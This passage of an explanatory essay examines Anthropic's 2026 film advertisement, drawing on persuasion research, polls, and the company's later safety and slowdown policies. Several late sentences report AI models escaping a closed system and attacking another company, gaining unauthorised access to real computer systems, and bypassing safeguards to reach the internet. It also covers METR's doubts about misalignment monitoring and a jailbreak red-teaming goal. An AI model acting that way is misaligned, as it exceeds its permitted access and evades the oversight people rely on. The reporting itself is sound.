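Amodei made a plainer admission in his August post, writing that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, "including Anthropic", was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. The film contains no similar statement, and a chief executive preparing to sell shares gains little from making one except a reputation for candour.

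## Whether showing the dangers of AI wins or loses trust

A company that talks about the dangers of its own industry may earn a reputation for candour or only remind people of the dangers. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on messages that frighten people and on messages that concede points against the sender. Most concerned health campaigns or ordinary products, and none involved Anthropic's film, but they are better evidence of its likely effect than posts on X.

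### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by showing them a threat, usually followed by a way to avoid it. A typical example is a picture of a diseased lung above the number of a helpline for smokers. The standard account of when fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In her model, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems slight or remote, they take no further interest. If it seems serious, they become frightened and consider whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

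Smokers who believe the helpline can help them may ring it, which Witte calls danger control. Smokers who think nothing will help are still frightened, so they deal with the fear instead of the danger. They look away, tell themselves the risk is exaggerated or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate them. Witte calls this fear control, and a more frightening picture only gives people in that state a stronger reason to reject the message.

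*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a more frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the more frightening messages moved people modestly towards the recommended view or action, by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of those who saw the more frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

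As Witte would expect, messages worked better when they assured people that they could act or that acting would help. Their average effect was 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without such an assurance. Messages without it still worked a little on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no benefit from raising the fear from moderate to high, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison. If the burning house had already alarmed a viewer, the headstones may have added little.

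Two years earlier, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favourable result. Their paper, *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did, and six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people also had strong reason to believe in the remedy, with an effect size of 0.31. Six studies are few, but their design is better suited to this question than that of the larger analysis, which mostly compares experiments on different subjects, some of which happened to include a remedy. The two analyses disagree about whether a threat without a remedy does a little good or none, but neither suggests that it does much.

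### What a frightened viewer could do

The film shows large threats and offers viewers almost nothing to do about them. Its only instruction is "keep thinking", and the brakes question concerns an action that hardly any viewer could take. The website invites people to send in a question. In Witte's terms, self-efficacy is high because sending a question is easy, but response efficacy is low because a viewer who fears for her job has little reason to believe that a question to Anthropic will protect it.

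Her model would therefore predict a good deal of fear control, including suspicion of manipulation. The Instagram complaint about duping people fits that prediction, and some of the jokes may too. But people also mock films that haven't frightened them, and the critics gave reasons for their distrust that were unrelated to fear. Anthropic could use Witte's model to dismiss any critic as scared, so the model explains very little of the mockery unless someone measures how viewers felt.

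It is also doubtful whether the film is a fear appeal in the strict sense. The messages in the experiments describe harm that will come to people *if they ignore the advice*, whereas the harms in the film would come whatever the viewer did. The film fits the definition better if the remedy is Anthropic itself, so that people see a threat and then the brand of a company that takes it seriously. Critics who call gloom Claude's business model read it roughly this way. Even so, the film doesn't mention anything Anthropic does to reduce the danger, so it lacks the assurance that makes fear appeals work better.

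The hopeful ending might also work by making viewers feel relieved. In 1998 the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat reported blowing a police whistle at jaywalkers in Poland. Those who turned round and found no policeman were more willing than other pedestrians to fill in a questionnaire moments later. Dolinski and Nawrat thought that sudden relief briefly made people less thoughtful. A viewer whose mood lifts halfway through the film might likewise be more receptive to its slogan. But the jaywalkers felt relief because the danger had gone, and the film's hopeful lines don't remove the dangers it shows.

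Who sends the message probably also matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that fear appeals from corporations might work less well than those from a respected public institution or a friend, but too few studies described the sender for them to test this. A few of the experiments they collected did vary the sender's credibility, including one from 1975 in which the Japanese psychologist Fukada urged women to get tested for syphilis. Each effect below comes from a comparison of 76 women.

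| | Less credible sender | More credible sender |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reason to believe in the remedy | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Strong reason to believe in the remedy | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Anthropic's position, at least among viewers who already distrust AI companies, resembles the top left cell, the only combination in which the frightening message did worse than the milder one. This is weak evidence, since the groups were small and, in a 2008 experiment, de Hoog and colleagues found a slightly larger effect from the less credible sender.

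All these experiments measured whether people accepted the advice, not whether they trusted the adviser. A smoker can quit because of an advertisement and still resent whoever made it. Research on messages that admit weaknesses is closer to Anthropic's problem, because it often measures the sender's credibility directly.

### Admitting the other side's points

A two-sided message tries to persuade people while admitting points against its own side, as when a hotel advertises its quiet rooms but mentions that it has no lift. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis found that, compared with one-sided advertisements, two-sided ones seemed more novel, made the advertiser more credible and led people to think of fewer objections. They also improved attitudes to the brand and people's intention to buy. The usual explanation is that people wonder why a company would volunteer a fault and conclude that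 it is honest.

O'Keefe had found more mixed results in 1999 by separating messages that answer opposing points from messages that only mention them. In advertising, only mentioning opposing points made the source more credible but the message no more persuasive. On other subjects, mentioning them without answering them made the source no more credible and the message less persuasive, while answering them improved both credibility and persuasiveness.

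Anthropic's film partly fits both categories. It is an advertisement, but it is about a public controversy and has no product to demonstrate. It also leaves the doubts it raises unanswered, since hope for cures doesn't address fears about jobs. If people respond to it as they do to ordinary advertising, Anthropic should gain some credibility and lose nothing. If they respond as they would to a speech about AI policy, the unanswered doubts should make them harder to persuade.

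The doubts are also unusually serious for an advertisement. Ayn Crowley and Wayne Hoyer argued in 1994 that answering a doubt matters most when it concerns something the audience cares about. A missing lift is a tolerable fault, but the argument over AI is mostly about whether it can be trusted. *The credibility of refutation in two-sided anti-drug messages* describes an experiment in which 853 adolescents found messages against binge drinking and marijuana more credible when they answered the opposing points than when they left them open. To answer the brakes question in the same way, Anthropic would have had to say who would stop AI development and when. Five months earlier, it had dropped its own promise to stop alone.

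Anthropic also admits no fault of its own in the film, whereas in the usual experiment a brand admits a fault in its product. Viewers therefore have less reason to think the company is honest, and those who already knew Anthropic for its warnings could attribute the film to habit or strategy.

In three experiments, Costa Filho found that two-sided advertisements could win over people who generally distrust advertising. This is encouraging for Anthropic if viewers doubt the film because it is an advertisement, but less so if they object to what the company makes, as the Instagram commenter did.

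*Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* summarises earlier research as finding that people trust the source of a two-sided message more but tend to like the message itself less. Creative Moment's reviewer had nearly the opposite reaction, admiring the film but distrusting its humility. One review doesn't overturn those experiments, but it suggests that not every viewer saw the film as a simple confession.

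The film's effect was probably small. *A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals* (Hornik and Miniero, 2010) compared seven common techniques using results from 142,443 people. Two-sided messages had the weakest effect, with a correlation of 0.10 with people's responses, and fear was also weak. The correlation was 0.37 for humour and 0.18 for comparison with a competitor. Anthropic's February advertisements combined humour with comparison, while its July film combined fear with doubt. By these averages, Anthropic replaced two stronger techniques with two of the weaker ones, though averages for ordinary products may not apply to a company trying to seem responsible.

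### The headstones and mortality salience

Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, argued that the shot of the headstones exploits mortality salience, the effect that reminders of death are supposed to have on people's attitudes. He called this one of the most robust findings in psychology.

The idea comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and by feeling that they live up to its values. If so, people reminded of death should defend those beliefs more strongly. In a typical experiment, American students write about either their own death or a neutral subject, then read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that students who wrote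 about death will favour the patriotic essayist by a wider margin than the other students will.

For a long time the evidence looked excellent. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, which is large for social psychology. But such an average can mislead if researchers publish only their successes. Many Labs 4, a joint replication led by Richard Klein and published in 2022, avoided that problem because the laboratories committed to reporting whatever they found. Seventeen of them repeated a 1994 experiment with 1,550 participants, and some used a procedure designed with advice from the original researchers. They could not reproduce the effect with or without that procedure.

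Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski defended the theory against this result. They argued that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that once they excluded these, an effect appeared among laboratories following the expert procedure. Julia Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data in many different ways and concluded that, on the whole, it counted against the effect. One failed replication doesn't refute hundreds of experiments on many different outcomes, but it does make "one of the most robust findings in psychology" an unfair description.

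Fear appeals provide a separate test, because many of them mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues used 89 such samples to test several predictions from terror management theory and found support for none. One prediction was that mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something they take pride in, such as a tan. The estimates leaned that way but were too imprecise to count as support. The researchers classed a message as mentioning death only if it contained the word "death", so a silent picture of headstones would not have counted.

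Even if the effect is real, the theory doesn't predict that headstones make people trust whoever shows them, as Roemmele's argument requires. Reminders of death are supposed to strengthen what people *already* believe, so a viewer who admires technology companies might warm to Anthropic, while one who thinks they threaten ordinary life might turn further against it. The shortness of the shot doesn't rule out an effect, since supporters of the theory have reported effects from words flashed too fast to read. Viewers can object to the shot as tasteless without supposing that it influences them without their knowledge.

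### The argument of August 2026

Five weeks after the film appeared, people in the industry began arguing in public about whether Anthropic's warnings were turning Americans against AI. The investor Gavin Baker started it on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Baker blamed Amodei for adding to a hostility that had made it harder to build data centres and might make the United States lose its lead. Сизов (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, a Ukrainian report, adds that Baker thought Amodei had lost the argument over regulation. Baker suggested that Amodei, as the future head of one of the world's most important companies, should try to be a more positive advocate for his industry.

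Amodei, who rarely uses social media, replied on X on Saturday 15 August. He said that he had written about AI's benefits as much as its risks, and that short clips online made him sound gloomier than he was. In the passage that Willison reproduces, he agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a serious problem but denied that warnings were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes "go back decades". He thought most people now regarded the claim that AI will cure cancer as deceptive. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his conclusion that honesty about risk is right in itself and that, for public trust, it is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring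 risks that people can sense anyway.

That cautious conclusion is close to what O'Keefe found for advertising, where admitting doubts raised credibility without reducing persuasion. But Amodei was also defending essays and interviews, and outside advertising, doubts left unanswered made messages less persuasive. His argument would be stronger for warnings that come with a proposal. Ma mentions one, Amodei's support for a body like FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, but the film doesn't include any.

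Amodei's history of distrust is only partly right. Americans' trust in their government has been falling since the 1960s, but for much of that time they liked technology companies. In 2015, 71% told the Pew Research Center that such companies had a positive effect on the country, and by 2019 only 50% did. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so he is still right that its warnings did not begin the decline, though they could have added to it later.

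Ten days after the post, Gioino answered with a comparison to airlines. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large stretches of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because each might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am advertised its security anyway. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn told her that this finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe". Gioino also cites the linguist George Lakoff, who pointed out that people told not to think of an elephant will think of one.

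The comparison reasonably suggests that anxious customers dislike reminders of danger, but Pan Am is an odd example. In 1986 it announced a special security programme and charged transatlantic passengers five dollars to help pay for it, and a presidential commission later found serious failings in its security. The bombing discredited Pan Am's promise to keep passengers safe. Anthropic's film doesn't reassure viewers that AI is safe, so the lesson of Lockerbie applies better to a company that claims its AI is safe and then has an accident.

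Airlines could also stay quiet about the dangers of flying because others were dealing with the subject. Governments certify aircraft, investigators publish reports on crashes, and the law requires the safety demonstration before take-off, as Gioino herself notes, so passengers don't have to rely on advertisements to learn whether flying is dangerous. AI companies face much less outside inspection, and their silence would leave people knowing less. AI can also harm people who don't use it. Someone who never uses a chatbot may still lose a job to AI, whereas people who are afraid of flying can take a train.

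Not all industries follow the airlines' rule. Volvo has spent decades selling cars by talking about crashes. It could do so because it had something to offer frightened drivers, beginning with the three-point seat belt in 1959. Witte's model explains Volvo's success better than a general rule against mentioning danger does. Gioino claims that a general audience came away from Anthropic's film remembering a dystopian future brought on by every AI company. She may be right, but she offers no survey or test of viewers to support this.

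Other writers thought both sides focused too much on messaging. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, complained that executives speak of "trust" as if a little showmanship could restore it, when people object to data centres next door and to technology that makes their lives worse. His main example was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had published a 6,500-word essay on AI's promise and found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom". The complaint is fair to Zuckerberg but less so to Amodei, who had said that marketing would not work. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* agreed with Amodei's diagnosis and added that the industry's many promises had so far produced little benefit.

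Sacks had warned that an AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He was talking about regulation, but his example also applies to trust, because diners don't need to trust each restaurant's owner when an inspector has been in the kitchen. If Amodei is right that people have long distrusted companies in general, an outside check should increase their confidence more than either a cheerful or a frank advertisement.

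### What polls can show

Polls in 2026 found that Americans, particularly young ones, were wary of AI. Most of the figures below come from Gioino's article, but the comparison with 2021 and the survey by CNBC and Generation Lab come from The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | More than half are more concerned, up from 37% in 2021 |
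| Pew | AI's speed, and its effect over 20 years | Most say it is advancing too fast; a small minority expect a positive effect |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good | Nearly half of adults under 30 say more harm |
| Quinnipiac | How often people trust AI | More than three-quarters say rarely or sometimes |
| CNBC and Generation Lab | Whether people aged 18 to 34 trust named executives to act responsibly with AI | More than three in four distrust Amodei; about 70% distrust Altman and Zuckerberg |

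The wording of the questions affects what these numbers mean. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, so those who aren't mainly concerned are not all enthusiasts. Gallup has also offered a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Quinnipiac figure combines "rarely" with "sometimes", although a person who trusts a chatbot only sometimes may be using it sensibly. None of the first four questions mentions Anthropic, and someone could fear AI and still think Anthropic is the best of the companies making it.

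The CNBC survey comes closest to testing whether candour earns trust. Amodei has warned about AI for years, but he did slightly worse among young adults than Altman and Zuckerberg, which suggests that the warnings had not won them over. Part of the reason may be his 2025 statement that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which many people of that age hold or hope to get. Ma reports that he has since softened his forecast. It is also unclear how many respondents knew who Amodei was, and those who didn't may have given their opinion of AI companies instead.

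The trend also cannot settle the disagreement between Baker and Amodei. In Pew's surveys, nearly all of the rise in concern came about three years before the film, between December 2022, when 38% were more concerned than excited, and the summer of 2023, when 52% were. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the first of those surveys, so most people first heard of it or tried it between the two. Altman and Amodei also signed the statement on extinction in that period. People may have been reacting to the technology, to the warnings or to both.

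The effect of a single advertisement would be almost impossible to detect in such figures. If a fifth of American adults saw the film and 2% of them became more worried about AI, national concern would rise by 0.4 percentage points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Two polls would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* if each included roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8/*d*)² people, where *p* is the share who are worried. With *p* at one half and *d* at 0.004, that is about 245,000 people in each poll.

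An effect that small is plausible. *Meta-Analysis of Advertising Effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2026) analysed 538 estimates of how far sales respond to a brand's advertising spending. After better corrections for bias, such as the tendency to publish only striking results, its overall estimate was less than a fifth of earlier ones. The study measured sales rather than trust, but it is a reason not to expect one film to change a nation's opinion.

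Even very large polls wouldn't isolate the film's effect, because other things happened that summer. In July, according to Kahn, some of OpenAI's models escaped from the closed system researchers were running them in and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A rise in concern between June and August could have come from that attack, from job cuts or from a data centre planned nearby. Comparing people who remember the film with people who don't would be little better, since those who already worry about AI may be more likely to notice and remember it.

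A randomised experiment could isolate the film's effect on trust. Researchers would show it to half of a large group, show the other half an unrelated advertisement, and ask everyone the same questions about AI and Anthropic immediately and some weeks later. Other groups could watch only the dark half of the film, or a version that answers the brakes question. If the version with an answer earned more trust than the original, the unanswered doubts would likely explain the difference. If every version did equally badly, viewers would more likely be objecting to the company than to the film's content.

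## The promise to answer the questions, and what has come of it

A better film is unlikely to change the minds of viewers who object to Anthropic itself, but the company's actions might. Viewers can judge those actions against the commitments in its announcement of 9 July. Anthropic said that, in return for people's hardest questions about AI, it would "publicly track and report the specific actions we're taking to address those questions". It also promised to be clear about how it "might fall short of our stated goals".

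Anthropic promised only to report its actions, although Orosa wrote that it was promising to answer the questions in public. Someone who asks whether her job will exist in ten years could be told about a research grant in reply. Anthropic also chose to measure its shortcomings against goals it sets itself, so it could meet every goal and still leave most of the questions unanswered.

### Could anyone check it?

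Orosa called the pledge a "measurable promise" with a "built-in accountability check". Outsiders can check a promise most easily if it names an action, sets a date, comes with a public record and leaves the verdict to somebody else. Anthropic has made other promises that come much closer to this standard. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records what became of a goal that the company set in February 2026 for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). The company wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards.

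| | The July promise | The red-teaming goal |
|---|---|---|
| Named action | None yet | Build a method that matches the outside testers |
| Date | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Public record | Promised, in no stated form | The original goal, its status and the result |
| Outside judge | None named | None, though outsiders' findings set the standard |

Anthropic declared the red-teaming goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of rewards programmes that ran from April to September. A sceptic could dispute the comparison because Anthropic made it, but would at least know what to dispute. The July promise has only one of the four features, a commitment to publish a record. It sets no date, so no one can judge whether Anthropic is late in keeping it.

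Some of the difference comes from the subject, since jailbreaks are easier to count than progress on a question about what work means. But Anthropic could have promised a first report by a particular month, or a reply to the ten most common questions, without knowing any of the answers.

The Anthropic Institute, one of two bodies named in the announcement that might seem able to check the company's work, can't be the outside judge because it is part of Anthropic. It is a research group that studies AI's effects on society. Anthropic put one of its founders, Jack Clark, in charge and combined three existing teams, which test the limits of its models, study how people use AI, and track AI's effect on jobs and the economy. The Institute promises to report candidly and to talk to workers who face losing their jobs. It may well be the best-placed group to answer people's questions, because it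 has information that only the builders of the most advanced models have.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Its newest member is the physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, whose appointment Anthropic announced in October. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, but it may also ask for an outside review of the company's reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not asked for a review of the August report and thought it should at least do so next time. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher and describes both the trust and the board as weak, opaque and influenced by investors. The trustees may have been satisfied with the August report, or they may have deferred to the company, and people outside the company can't tell which.

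### The two surveys

Anthropic had already asked many people about AI before it invited the public to send in questions. In its largest survey of the general public, the Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, four weeks before the film.

YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in the smallest, then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population by state, age, gender, education and race. People in small states had a much better chance of taking part than Californians, and correcting for that reduces precision somewhat. A simple random sample of 51,993 would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/51,993), or about 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic gives 0.6, equivalent to a simple random sample of roughly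 27,000. That is still very precise, and sampling error is the smallest of the survey's problems. A bigger one is that all the respondents had joined YouGov's online panel. Weighting can give older people their proper share of the sample, but it can't correct for differences in how people who join online panels and people who don't think.

Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves, at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. These figures include people who were only "somewhat worried". Curing diseases was the most popular hope, with 48% placing it among their top three. The film's lines about jobs and cures therefore reflect what many Americans told YouGov. The brakes question is less typical, because respondents worried more about criminals, terrorists and surveillance than about AI "going rogue". Asked to choose up to three ways to make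 sure AI served humanity, 27% chose slowing its development and 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm.

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reported the two leading fears in a headline that is easy to misread. Sixty-four percent of respondents had one fear and 56% had the other, but they weren't necessarily the same people. At least 20% must have had both (64 + 56 − 100 = 20), and at most 56% did. The published totals don't show the exact figure.

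The most awkward result for Anthropic is that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government at 20% and independent experts at 43%. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But a month later it invited people to send it their questions, which left an AI company to decide what to do about them and to report on its own work.

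The other large study was of Claude's users. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, using 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations, which Anthropic's staff checked for identifying details.

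Interviews can uncover reasons that a tick-box survey misses. Many people began by saying that they wanted to be more productive, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families. One worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The study also found hope and fear in the same people. Those who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it. This gives some support to the film's mix of hope and fear, though Claude asked about hopes before fears and the film reversed that order.

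Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive, and that the interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using. About two-thirds of them viewed AI positively overall. They came from 159 countries, but nearly half were from North America and Western Europe. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them.

The Public Record gives some idea of how much a product's users differ from the public. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The heaviest users, who relied on it daily both at work and at home, made up about 6% of the population. They worried less about every harm listed and were less willing to slow AI down, but were slightly more likely than the public as a whole to want the government involved (74% to 71%).

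Only 22% of Claude's users raised jobs or the economy as a concern, against 64% in the Public Record, but comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the gap. YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms and asked about each, while Claude's users had to name their own. Many more people will agree that something worries them than will bring it up unprompted. For the same reason, the 6.7% of users who mentioned extinction or loss of control over AI doesn't show how many would call it a concern if asked.

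In both studies Anthropic chose the questions. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) conceded that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' own questions and not those of outside researchers. Anthropic had let three outside groups design studies of how people use Claude, although its own staff collected the data. An open call for questions should help, because members of the public choose the subject. But only Anthropic will know what they asked unless it publishes the questions or at least a fair summary.

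### What Anthropic had published by December

Five months after the film, Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on the questions it received, a count of them, a list of the most common ones or an account of what it did about each. There also seems to be no second round of the Public Record, which Anthropic plans to repeat regularly. The initiative's website does show some questions from people the company interviewed, and by July it had a link labelled "See our progress so far".

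The closest thing to a progress record is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, a web page that was online by October and introduces a longer document of the same name. Anthropic says there that it plans to add to the record over time. The page groups Anthropic's work under five "pillars", goals written as if already achieved, such as "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) has a section titled "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved", apparently a reference to this pillar. The web page doesn't mention the questions that people sent in.

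The longer document, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), has two or three pages on each pillar and ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company intends to publish one every year, which goes beyond the statement to shareholders that Delaware law requires. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith", and opens with examples. One is from Burkina Faso, where a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital charts. The charts showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, and the team is investigating why.

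Examples like this are specific enough for a journalist to check with the organisations involved, and they relate to the film's hopeful questions about medicine. But Anthropic chose which successes to include, and none of the opening examples concerns job losses or what would happen if AI needed to be stopped. The report assesses Anthropic against the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) quotes a 2021 version that instead mentioned humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Both versions are so broad that almost anything useful the company does could count as progress.

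A reader who sent in a question about jobs could look under the pillars on prosperity and on sharing AI's benefits, but wouldn't learn whether the question had made any difference. To keep the July promise, Anthropic would need to connect its actions to the questions it received. Otherwise it can list work it had already planned, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the invitation changed anything.

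Anthropic has taken some actions that address the film's questions, though it has not presented them as replies. On jobs, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, the first 5% would be worth more than $50 billion. Anthropic gives helping workers as one example of how it might use the money, and mentions direct payments to particular groups of people. The fund would be far larger than the $200 million Anthropic had already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, but Anthropic will own it outright, and helping workers is so far only a possibility.

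Anthropic's record on admitting failures is mixed. On 30 July, three weeks after the film came out, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, review its analysis. Few companies would want to publish this while asking the public for trust. But Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a wrongly configured system, not as evidence that Claude had bad goals. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living, criticised the letter, and the company later retreated from it. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

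### The brakes question after the film

Critics seem to have paid little attention to what became of the public's questions, but they have written a great deal about Anthropic's policy on slowing down. So "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" is the easiest of the film's questions to follow up.

Anthropic had addressed the question of slowing AI development five weeks before the film. On 4 June, three days after filing for its stock market listing (according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*), the company published a report on AI that helps to build its own successors. It favoured giving the world the option to slow down or pause. Fast Company Middle East reported that the aim was to let society, and research on making AI behave as intended, catch up. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) adds the company's warning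 that a slowdown by one developer alone could backfire if less careful ones kept going. By calling for this option, Anthropic had already implied that the world didn't have it.

In February, the same reasoning had led the company to drop its promise to stop even if other developers did not. The new policy states that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, as reported by the Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the change. Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress. The argument against pausing is strongest for a long pause by a company whose rivals are close behind and careless, and much weaker for a pause of a month or two, which would be unlikely to end a company's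 safety research.

Calvin counted the change among nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic still put safety first. Another was a second, weaker set of safety rules, with nothing binding on how Anthropic uses its models internally. A model can help build a more powerful successor without being released, so rules that apply only to released models would miss the danger the June report was about. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying its powerful Mythos model. His list is good evidence that the company sometimes slows down by choice. But a promise to stop is useful to others because it limits flexibility, and they can't rely on a company's future choices in the same way.

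Whether anyone needs to slow down yet depends on how dangerous the models are. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals of their own was low as of July. METR examined that judgement in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how the models were trained. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

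METR's conclusion is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but worrying about later. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, each more capable model is less safe. A company in that position needs to know in advance when it will stop, because it may not notice the danger in time.

By then the industry had begun to talk about slowing down. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower progress but not a halt. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Trent was unimpressed, and wrote that Anthropic used existential risk as marketing. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers much less united than the companies. That month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after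 one of them bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

Anthropic also began to disclose more to outsiders. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as one of them, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Accenture also sends engineers to Anthropic's training programme, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is checking. Evaluators could only report a danger, because nothing in the plan lets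 them stop a training run.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days. But they restrict only one use of each model, and Amodei called the measure a small first step.

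These delays slightly weaken the argument in the February policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back alone for a time, and neither lost its place among the leading developers. The delays don't refute the argument, because both were short and each company chose when to resume.

### Limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic's reply

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal offered an answer to the film's most alarming question, less than five months after Altman joked that the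 film looked like satire.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts a piece of text after pre-training. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

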